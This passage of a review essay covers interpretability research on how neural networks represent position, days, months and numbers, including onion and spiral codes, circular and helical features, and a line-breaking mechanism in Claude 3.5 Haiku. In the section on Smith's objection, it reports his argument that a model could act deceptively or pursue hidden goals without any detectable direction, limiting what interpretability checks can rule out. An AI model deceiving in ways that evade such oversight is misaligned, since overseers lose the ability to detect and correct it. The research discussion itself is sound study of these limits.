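Describing the onion as a code of pure magnitude is a simplification. In the formula for the edit, each channel has its own decay rate, so directions can change. If one channel shrinks to 0.3 of its previous value at each position and another to 0.6, a token with the vector (1, 1) in first place becomes (0.3, 0.6) in second and (0.09, 0.36) in third, turning from 45 degrees to 63 and then to 76.

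Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) examined this turning directly in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*. They studied an LSTM, a close relative of the GRU, with 128 hidden units. It had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words as sequences of speech sounds, or phonemes. To isolate each phoneme's contribution, they subtracted the network's state before reading the phoneme from its state afterwards.

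These contributions shrank from one position to the next, as the onion hypothesis predicts. But a phoneme's directions were similar at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular at distant ones, whereas a pure magnitude code would keep its direction the same at every position. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates by a fixed angle with each position.

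Neighbouring phonemes could have caused the change in direction, so the researchers tested the spiral with edits that ignored neighbours. When an edit was meant to turn a real word into a made-up one, the spiral formula succeeded 72% of the time, the original onion formula 63%, and swaps between separate subspaces for each position 0%. When an edit was meant to turn a made-up word into a real one, the rates were 93%, 90% and 10%. The spiral helped most from the fourth position on, where the scales are so small that they are hard to tell apart.

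The spiral formula has fewer parameters than the onion formula, so extra flexibility does not explain its advantage. But adding the same rotation to the original onion formula made it slightly worse. The rotation helped only when the scale had to shrink steadily.

The result supports Csordás and colleagues on the main point, because position again has no subspace of its own and the vector's magnitude carries part of the information. It also suggests that onion representations and separate subspaces may be two ends of a range. With no rotation, all positions share the same directions. If each step rotated a token's vector by 90 degrees into new dimensions, every position would have its own directions and linear probes would work. Momeni and colleagues have studied only one network so far, and they propose testing whether the angle grows towards 90 degrees in larger ones.

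They also looked for the pattern in electrode recordings from people listening to speech. In the auditory cortex, the change in activity from one phoneme to the next became smaller later in a word (rank correlation −0.38), and the decline remained when they compared phonemes that were about equally predictable. The size of the change therefore contains information about position, though the brain may not use it. There were too few recordings to test for rotation.

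Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that their finding may be narrow. An onion representation works for a memory that a network reads in order or in reverse, but it cannot give direct access to any item on request. They tested only GRUs, and only the small ones relied on the onion representation alone. They suspect that other gated networks use similar codes, and think transformers might too.

### Smith's wider objection

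In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, criticised a view that combines the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis with what he calls monosemanticity, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Together, these assumptions imply that a large enough catalogue of directions would completely describe a model.

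Smith gives several reasons to doubt that every direction has such a meaning. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. The counter has a clear function, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model has a direction like this, researchers could easily misread it, because they usually interpret a direction by looking at the texts that activate it most. Smith had seen a milder version of this problem in small language models. In the mechanism he was studying, some directions marked whether a noun was singular or plural, but they seemed to have a narrower meaning when judged by the texts that activated them most. He concluded that the meaning of a direction depends on how the network uses it.

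A larger dictionary of features does not always describe a model better. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. An oversized dictionary could learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". It would reconstruct the activations well but hide the fact that the model represents colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for each text in the data without explaining anything.

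His deeper objection concerns knowledge that a system does not store as a separate item. He takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A representation is explicit if some part of the system stands for the thing represented, as a spreadsheet cell can stand for a price. It is tacit if the system behaves as though it has the knowledge but no part of it stands for what is known.

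Smith argues that some knowledge must be tacit. Suppose a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to choose a move on the imagined board, which is much the same problem. If that required another mental picture, the process would never end. At some point, a mechanism has to produce the right behaviour without looking anything up. A network might follow the rule for moving a knight through a collection of small mechanisms, none of which explicitly encodes the rule.

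Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses one move because a search 200 moves deep gave a better expected result, the reason may not be stored anywhere inside it. Similarly, a bacterium behaves in ways that promote its reproduction without representing that goal anywhere. Smith applies this to AI safety, arguing that a model could act deceptively or pursue a goal without having a direction for either. A search for directions can still find some worrying features, but it cannot guarantee that there are no others.

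Tacit knowledge is a more radical challenge than the onion. The right decoder can list every token in an onion because each is still explicit, but no decoder can list knowledge that the network never stored as an item. The evidence is also weaker, since Smith's argument establishes that tacit knowledge is possible and probably unavoidable at some level, but not that a language model's goals or intentions are tacit. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that its designers wrote, and Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. One reader wondered whether someone could build a small model in which some knowledge was tacit but not explicit, which would make the idea easier to test.

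### Replies in defence of directions

The same reader pointed out that we may be unable to tell whether the strong form of the hypothesis is false, or true but with many directions that mean nothing to people. Smith replied that a structure with a clear function that does not fit the model of one-dimensional directions would count as evidence against it, and he cited the work on circles by Engels and colleagues. He conceded that a defender could rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more loosely. Allowing two-dimensional features, for example, accommodates the circles, but it would not help with the onion, because a larger subspace would still contain all the positions mixed together.

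Another reader gave a reason to expect features to be directions. When a layer has to combine several pieces of information and make decisions based on them, it helps to keep them in distinguishable subspaces, and each decision has a direction perpendicular to its boundary. Smith found this plausible but considered it an empirical question. He thought the best reason to believe in directions was that researchers kept finding robust examples.

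The onion fits this second reader's argument better than one might expect. At each step of the repeat task, the GRU has to output only one token, and that token makes the largest contribution to the state, so a linear probe can read it. The probe fails on later tokens only until the GRU has to output them. A defender could therefore make the narrower claim that a network makes information linearly readable by the time it uses it. This would justify using linear probes to read what the network is about to use, but not to catalogue everything it has stored, which is what an overseer would want.

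*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives another possible reason to expect features to be directions. Many networks rescale their activation vectors to a standard length between layers, which preserves features that depend on direction but not those that depend on overall length. This is only a partial objection to onion representations, because they depend on the relative sizes of the contributions to a vector, which do not change when the whole vector is rescaled. The paper attributes onion-like codes to both small language models and recurrent networks, but it cites Csordás and colleagues, who trained only GRUs.

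Olah himself doubted that any of his definitions would last, but he thought an imperfect theory could still be productive for a long time.

In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have said outright that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. He now thought that an infinite regress had probably always been fatal to any version in which directions have simple meanings. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept, and so on. He found it more defensible to say that directions are a model's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them, but he remained sceptical of that too. He also thought that far fewer researchers still held the strong view, and that sparse autoencoders were more useful for exploring and debugging models than for finding their true variables.

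## Whether models compute with the circles and curves they contain

A language model could contain a circle of months without using it, since word embeddings form such circles from text statistics alone. If a model does use a circle, it may use it to carry information, so that later layers can use it to identify which day or month the text mentions. Or the model may compute with the circle, for example by rotating Monday by two-sevenths of a turn to reach Wednesday. There is good evidence that some models use calendar circles to carry information, but the most detailed study of calendar arithmetic in a language model found that the model uses ordinary addition.

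### Replacing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues tested three models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts paired every day of the week with offsets of one to seven days, and every month with offsets of one to twelve months. The table shows how many prompts each model answered correctly.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
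|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has circles for days and months but did about as well as chance, so having a circle is not enough to do the calculation. The two larger models did much better, but they failed at the same kind of sum when it was written in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

To find out whether the larger models use their circles, the researchers first located the circle at the token for the day. They took the first five principal components of the activations there and fitted a linear map from these to two numbers, cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. They call this map a circular probe. They then changed the day during a run. To replace Monday with Friday in "Two days from Monday is", for example, they

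1. calculated Friday's point on the circle from the formula, without using any activations from a prompt about Friday,
2. put this point in the plane of the circle, and
3. replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts.

If the model uses the plane to represent the day, it should now favour Sunday over Wednesday. The third step is necessary because other parts of the activation may also encode "Monday", and later layers could use those instead.

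In early layers, this swap changed the models' preferences almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about Friday, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than copying only the first five principal components, but that comparison is biased towards the circle because copying the components left information about the old day in the rest of the activation. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

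The swap also worked with the plane that Engels and colleagues had found by clustering dictionary vectors. At layer 8 of Mistral, it gave the new answer a logit (the score a model gives to a possible next token) that was on average 2.01 higher than the old answer's, compared with 2.58 higher with the circular probe. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the clustered plane still gave a difference of 2.32, but the probe had no effect. The clustering used no information about calendar arithmetic, and it therefore found a plane that the model uses for this task without being directed to it.

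These experiments show that two numbers are enough to determine which day the model starts from, but not that the model adds angles. The swap would work just as well if the model read "Friday" from the plane and looked up the answer in a memorised table.

The researchers also moved the point to 100 different angles and to distances between zero and twice the circle's radius. In Mistral, the top answer depended mostly on the angle. This would happen if the model reads an angle, but also if it has seven separate day detectors. If each detector measures how far the point lies along its own day's direction, and the highest reading wins, the winner depends only on the angle.

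Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer. At layer 25 of Mistral, they removed the parts of the activations that could be predicted from the starting day alone or the offset alone, and the remainder formed a clear circle of answer days. They suggested that the model may compute the answer with trigonometry, but it could also have found the answer another way and then represented it on a circle.

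### Six months after August is month 14

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B does something like this. Their account involves the two main parts of a transformer layer: attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which applies a non-linear function at each position separately. According to them, the model answers "What month is six months after August?" as follows:

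1. At the token "August", it represents the month on a circle.
2. Attention heads copy the month and the offset to the last token.
3. There, the MLP in layer 18 adds them as ordinary numbers: 6 + 8 = 14.
4. Later layers convert 14 to February.

To locate the addition, they looked for subspaces where swapping the contents between two prompts changes the answer predictably. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, more than 95% of swaps of the month or the offset worked. Just after it, the success rate for month swaps fell by about 80 percentage points and swaps of the answer started to work, so the model had combined the two inputs by then. But a circular probe like the one Engels and colleagues used could not reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

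The next experiment tested whether the model was counting round a circle of twelve, where 9 and 21 are the same point because both mean September. Feucht and colleagues copied activations in the answer's subspace from month prompts into unrelated addition prompts. When the activations came from "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, the sum of 8 and 6. It also gave different numbers for month prompts with sums of 3 and 15, although both mean March. More than 60% of these swaps gave the predicted sum, if answers exactly 100 too high are included, and none gave a month.

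The reverse swap also worked. Copying from "6+8=" into a month prompt made the model answer "February", and such swaps succeeded about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. They succeeded at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours.

Some of the model's mistakes came from the last step, converting the sum to a month. Feucht and colleagues took month prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", and copied activations from them into addition prompts. In 63% of these cases the model output the correct sum, so its original mistake came after the addition.

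The errors are also evidence against the idea that the model calculates on the calendar circle. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other. But Llama 3.1 answered all the month questions correctly when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, and only 55% of them when the sum was higher. For hours, the figures were 100% and 61%. Larger offsets explain part of the gap, but even with offsets of at most twelve months, the published percentages imply no errors in the 66 questions that stay within the year and 26 errors in the 78 that go past December.

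The models that Engels and colleagues studied do not show this pattern so clearly. Mistral got 6 of the 66 questions with answers in the same calendar year wrong, and 13 of the other 78, while Llama 3 8B made only one error. The pattern could be less clear because of the models or the wording of the prompts. Of Mistral's 19 errors, 18 were off by one month, which could result from a slightly wrong angle or a slightly wrong sum. We should therefore not assume that Mistral uses the same method as Llama 3.1.

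The two studies are compatible, because the model can represent August on a circle and then convert it to 8 before adding. Gupta and colleagues cite the result as evidence that a model can represent a concept on a circle without using the circle for the calculation. But Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts 14 to February, so it may still use the calendar circle for that step. They also did not test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July".

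### Adding numbers with clocks

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models use circles for ordinary addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and described the representation of each number *a* with nine coordinates. One is *a* itself, and the other eight are

cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

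For each value of T, the numbers go round a circle once every T steps. The whole shape is called a generalised helix because a point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix.

To test this description, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's version of the right one. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activation. The first nine principal components raised it by 6.13, and a curve built from nine powers of *a* raised it by 3.09. The circles without the line were almost as good as the full helix, at 6.83. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the helix does not succeed just because it has many coordinates to fit. But the principal components did better than the helix at dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, which suggests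 that the models represent numbers in other ways too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the "Clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition. The algorithm adds the two numbers' angles on each circle. For 27 + 15, this gives:

| Circle | Angle of 27 | Angle of 15 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | The answer is even |
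| T = 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | It is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Its last digit is 2 |
| T = 100 | 97.2° | 54° | 151.2° | Its last two digits are 42 |

The other circles help to separate neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle. A small error there would turn 42 into 41 or 43, but on the circle for T = 2, 42 is opposite both of them. Feucht and colleagues saw this effect in Llama 3.1. When they switched off two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as the month before or after the correct one.

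The circles may also explain why some swaps gave answers that were 100 too high. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each period divides 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle.

Adding two angles is harder for a network than adding two vectors. On the circle for T = 10, 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 15 is at (−1, 0). Their vector sum, (−1.31, −0.95), has an angle of 216 degrees, which would mean a last digit of 6. To get the correct angle, the network has to multiply coordinates:

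cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = (−0.31)(−1) − (−0.95)(0) = 0.31

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = (−0.95)(−1) + (−0.31)(0) = 0.95

The point (0.31, 0.95) is at 72 degrees, so the last digit is 2.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for their sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, the nine-coordinate helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. Kantamneni and Tegmark inferred from the calculation's inputs and outputs that the network adds angles, but they could not find the multiplications themselves. Other methods are possible, since small networks sometimes use circles differently, in the "Pizza" algorithm.

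Feucht and colleagues came closer to finding the multiplications. In Llama 3.1, each MLP neuron takes two linear readings of the activation, passes one through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other. They identified 28 of the MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2%, that write strongly to the subspace for the sum. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

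In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for the starting point and the other for the offset, so the product of the readings combines the two. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. When the task is to find the time four hours after 18:00, the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to 22 on that group's circle. On plain addition, however, both readings of every neuron respond to both numbers, so it is less clear how the product gives the sum.

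They also found directions for these circles using only plain addition problems, then steered the model along them to change the sum in calendar prompts. For example, changing the sum in "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally shifted as intended, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, so the activation may also carry the sum in a form that these circles do not cover.

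Llama 3.1 therefore seems to calculate with circles that suit base-10 numbers. This is mixed evidence for the view that features can have several dimensions. The model probably doesn't add with the calendar circle, the best-known example of such a feature. But the number circles are also two-dimensional, and there is better evidence that the model calculates with them.

### Counting characters to break a line

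*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a curve in a much more widely used model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict when a line will end. It receives tokens instead of characters, so it must work out how many characters the line already contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and decide whether the next word fits. In the main example, the width is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

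Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, which needs six principal components to cover 95% of the variance. A linear probe still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's good fit doesn't show that the model represents the count along one direction.

Removing these six dimensions from an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where a new line should start. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. As with the weekday swap, these experiments show that the space carries the information the model uses.

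The model's attention heads provide evidence that it also computes with the curve. A head computes how much to attend to each earlier position by multiplying activation vectors by learned matrices and taking dot products. Some heads rotate the curve for the character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The cosine similarity between the best-matching count and width vectors is about 0.25 before the rotation and almost 1 after it.

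In a simplified picture, each character takes up two degrees of a circle, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If a head turns every count forward by 16 degrees, the dot product between the turned count and the width is highest when eight characters remain. The same head works for a line that is 80 characters wide and already contains 72.

This would not work if the model represented each quantity as a single number along one direction, because the dot product would then be proportional to the count times the width. That product is 2,100 for 42 characters on a line of 50, and 2,400 for 30 characters on a line of 80, which still has plenty of room. No threshold on the product could detect the end of a line. The extra dimensions therefore make the calculation possible, which is a separate reason for having them besides the statistics of text.

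A single head cannot determine how many characters remain, because its output can be the same for 5 and 17. The model combines heads that rotate the curve by different amounts to get a clear estimate. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real data, this boundary identified where new lines should start with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

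The researchers also used their explanation of the mechanism to find inputs that disrupt it. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of a new line. Of the 180 pairs of characters they tried, only a few had a large effect, and most of those also looked like code or separators.

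### The same mechanism as features or as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found this mechanism through ordinary dictionary features. Ten of them represent the character count, and each responds to a range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. Two are active for most counts. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near the individual feature vectors.

The researchers argue that the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. In one, a head has a weight for each pair of a count feature and a width feature. In the other, it rotates a curve. The list of weights is accurate but unnecessarily long, and they call this extra length a "complexity tax". A defender of single directions can therefore accept that the model computes with a curve and still describe everything in terms of directions. But the list doesn't explain why, all along the range,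 a count feature has its largest weight with the feature for a slightly greater width, whereas a single rotation does.

The features were still essential to the discovery. The researchers first tried to understand the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities the model represents. They looked for a curve only after the features had led them to the character count and the line width. They also warn that the geometric description may be hard to find for concepts that are harder to measure than a character count.

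### Separating storage from computation

Of these studies, only the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku derives the operation on a curve directly from the model's weights. For number circles, the groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 are strong evidence of computation, while the evidence from GPT-J covers mainly the inputs and outputs. For calendar circles, the swaps show that models read the day or month from the circle, but no experiment has shown a language model adding angles on these circles.

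One useful test would copy sums from Mistral's month prompts into plain addition prompts, as Feucht and colleagues did with Llama 3.1. If Mistral then gave different numbers for 9 and 21, it would not be counting round a circle of twelve. A second test would do the opposite of the original swap and remove only the calendar plane at the last token, just before the model combines the month with the offset. If accuracy did not change, the calculation would not depend on that plane.

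Neither test would distinguish adding angles from looking up an answer. For numbers, researchers could tell the two apart by giving two circles inconsistent values. In 27 + 15, they could move 27 to the position of 8 on the circle for T = 10 and leave the other circles unchanged. A model that adds the angles on each circle separately would produce a last digit of 3 on that circle and 42 on the circle for T = 100. A model that first identifies the number and then looks up the sum would produce a single sum, and all its circles would be consistent with it.

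The calendar has only one circle, so researchers would have to rotate a day's representation by part of the angle between adjacent days and check whether the answer's angle moved by the same amount. Engels and colleagues tried angles between the days, but they recorded only the model's top answer, which has to jump from one day to the next whether or not the model computes with the circle. The full test would also require the points between two days to represent something, which is a separate question.

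## Whether the points between Monday and Tuesday mean anything

Averaging the activations for each day of the week gives seven points, and researchers draw a ring through them. The part of the ring between Monday and Tuesday could represent something, such as late Monday evening, or just connect two separate states. Olah's criterion, in Anthropic's July 2024 notes, was whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. This would favour treating the circle as one continuous feature instead of seven separate ones.

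Gupta and colleagues turned this into two requirements. Activations between the days have to occur naturally, and the model has to treat them as intermediate values. An activation that a researcher constructs can meet the second requirement without meeting the first.

### Very early and very late on Monday

Engels and colleagues noted that in most of their plots the days sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They plotted the activations from layer 30 of 32 on the first two principal components of the weekday activations. The very early phrase for each day lay closer to the previous day, and the very late one lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

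Olah's criterion predicts shifts in these directions, but Engels and colleagues only plotted the points. They did not check whether phrases unrelated to time cause similar shifts, or whether moving a point along the circle changes the model's predictions about the time.

### Moving along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved points along the circle. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The model's output probabilities also formed a loop, because the model gave most of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer.

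To steer the model from Monday to Thursday, they replaced its activation with 50 successive points along the curve. The probability moved smoothly to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they used a straight line through activation space instead, the probability jumped between days that were not neighbours. The total distance from the model's natural outputs was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the output follow its own loop. The resulting paths matched the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42).

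The distances between days along the two loops had a correlation of 0.99, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Any two days on a seven-day loop are one, two or three steps apart, so the distances along any two evenly spaced loops in calendar order will match almost perfectly. Even the straight-line distances between the corners of a regular heptagon have a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps.

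The steering results show that the curve passes through the days in the right order, but they are weaker evidence that the points between days mean anything. Halfway from Monday to Tuesday, the model divides its probability between the two names, which could reflect uncertainty about the day rather than a representation of a time between them. Layer 28 is also close to the output, and the expected answer is one of seven words. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments change outputs directly, and that they have not tested quantities a model uses on the way to an answer.

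### Steps in an early layer

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, at the token for the day. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", which don't particularly call for a weekday name next. Weekday names receive only 2% of the next-token probability there, compared with 74% after the arithmetic questions.

Moving the activation around the ring at a constant speed hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response. The difference between slow and fast stretches also grew as the effect of the early change passed through later layers.

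A calculation shows how one ring could produce both results. A point a quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday is about 13 degrees past Monday. Its dot product is 0.97 with the Monday vector and 0.78 with the Tuesday vector, a difference of 0.19. If the remaining layers multiply this difference by 5 and convert it to probabilities for the two days, Monday gets 72%. If they multiply it by 50, Monday gets more than 99.9%. At the halfway point, each day gets 50% in both cases. Strong amplification can thus turn a gradual change along the ring into a step in the output, and a change made in an early layer passes through more layers that can amplify it.

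The two studies also steered different representations. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the answer at the end of the question, whereas Gupta and colleagues changed the day named in the sentence. When Gupta and colleagues repeated their experiment on the arithmetic questions, changing the named day at layer 2 again produced steps, but changing the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth response. The smooth result therefore holds for the answer, but it does not show that the model treats the named day as a continuous quantity.

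### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly, by calculating how much a very small change at layer 2 alters the activation near the end of the network. They did this at 56 angles and 17 distances from the ring's centre. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended outward from the centre in straight lines. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between the days than at them.

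| Model | Changes along the ring | Changes in all directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The effect is large along the ring in the two newer models, but small when all directions count. In GPT-2 XL it almost disappears.

Earlier experiments linked low sensitivity to natural activations. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output, with boundaries where the output changes rapidly. Similar prompts tended to fall within the same region. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that real activations are surrounded by such low-sensitivity areas, but artificial activations built from dictionary vectors are not. On this evidence, the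 days look like activations that the model produces itself, while the points between them look more like artificial ones.

Weekday names might cause the pattern, since there are seven of them and steering around the ring changes their scores a lot. Gupta and colleagues therefore removed 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. This made the effect much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern were not weekday names, and their output vectors resembled those of weekday names no more than random tokens' vectors did.

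### Where the model keeps the time of day

If the ring represented time continuously, a clock time would determine where an activation lay within its day's part of the ring. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart on average, so if noon were at the day's usual position, midnight would be about 26 degrees away. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock times. The time shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shifts were in the same directions that Engels and colleagues had found, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

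Llama represents clock time mainly along a direction at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation between average activations for different hours lies outside that plane. Llama therefore represents "midnight on Tuesday" roughly as the Tuesday vector plus a midnight vector, just as a French text about dogs is represented as a French vector plus a dog vector under the ordinary form of the linear representation hypothesis.

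The researchers then checked which direction affects the model's predictions. For incomplete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they calculated the average hour the model expected. Moving the activation for Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day along the ring changed that average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also took the difference between "late" and "early" activations, removed the part that ran along the ring, and moved the activation the same distance in the remaining direction. This made the expected hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved it.

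This is the strongest evidence against the continuous interpretation, because it tests the meaning Olah proposed and includes an intervention that works. The results could still reflect a difference between models, since Engels and colleagues had observed the shifts in Mistral and these experiments used Llama.

### Unsure whether it is Monday or Wednesday

The space between days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. On a flat circle, the sum of the Monday and Wednesday vectors points in the same direction as the Tuesday vector. If a model averaged the two possibilities, uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday would look like a shorter Tuesday vector.

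Gupta and colleagues looked for points between days using 6,720 sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied how strongly each sentence favoured one day and read the activation at the final full stop. As the odds became more even, the activations moved towards the centre, with their average radius falling by 21–27%, but they did not move from one day's spoke towards the other's. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76–95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages, gave the same overall pattern.

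The activations did not follow the spokes exactly. For days two apart, their distance from the nearest spoke was about a fifth of the gap between neighbouring days, whether the sentence was certain or evenly balanced. For neighbouring days, the spokes were too close for the two groups of activations to separate cleanly, so the result is clearest for pairs such as Monday and Wednesday and weakest for pairs such as Monday and Tuesday.

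A single position on a spoke also cannot specify both candidate days. A shortened Monday vector could mean "Monday or Tuesday" or "Monday or Thursday", so if the model represents the second day, it must do so elsewhere in the activation.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

Intermediate points could have meanings other than time and uncertainty. For a broader test, Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used a third to find the weekday plane and examined the rest.

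The preceding text could have moved all seven days together, which would help explain why the activations seemed at first to fill much of the space between days. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. If the context adds (−0.2, 0.4) to every day, Monday moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.4), an angle of 27 degrees, which is about halfway to Tuesday's usual position. Tuesday shifts in the same way, so the two days are as distinct as before.

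To separate these possibilities, the researchers replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes a shift that all the days share, but not a rotation around the ring. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters, so the context had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

The remaining spread could still include small rotations. If all of it ran around the ring, it would correspond to about 13 degrees. The test also excludes phrases such as "Tuesday night", where the time comes after the day. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Tuesday" cannot depend on "night". At tokens after the weekday, the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size, and the day becomes much harder to read from the activations.

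### How far the result extends

Gupta and colleagues say that weekday names account for a substantial part of the sensitivity pattern. They also say that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations, because nobody fully understands what causes it. Their choice of curve could also explain the high sensitivity between days. If the model has a continuous path from Monday to Tuesday that bends through other dimensions, the fitted curve might miss it.

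*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports similar jumps elsewhere. Moving from one input's activation to another's can have little effect for most of the way, followed by a sudden change. A jump between Monday and Tuesday may therefore reveal more about how networks process activations in general than about weekdays. Repeating the sensitivity test on a continuous concept would show whether the test can produce a smooth result in an early layer. Gupta and colleagues suggest colour, but have not tried it yet.

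They also acknowledge that weekdays are a discrete concept and may be unusually likely to have discrete representations. The choice of layer may add to this, because after only two layers the activation for "Monday" may still depend heavily on the word itself. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) argues that there is no meaningful way to interpolate between the vectors for different words, although smooth interpolation is natural for images. The experiments on clock times and uncertainty are less open to this objection because they do not rely on the sensitivity measurements at layer 2.

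### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Probabilities are continuous, even over a few discrete possibilities. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained on sequences from processes with hidden states. One simple process outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats. An observer who doesn't know the current step gives each of the three a probability of 1/3. If the observer then sees a 1, it came either from the step that always outputs 1 or from the random step, which outputs 1 half the time. The first is twice as likely, so the following digit will be the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

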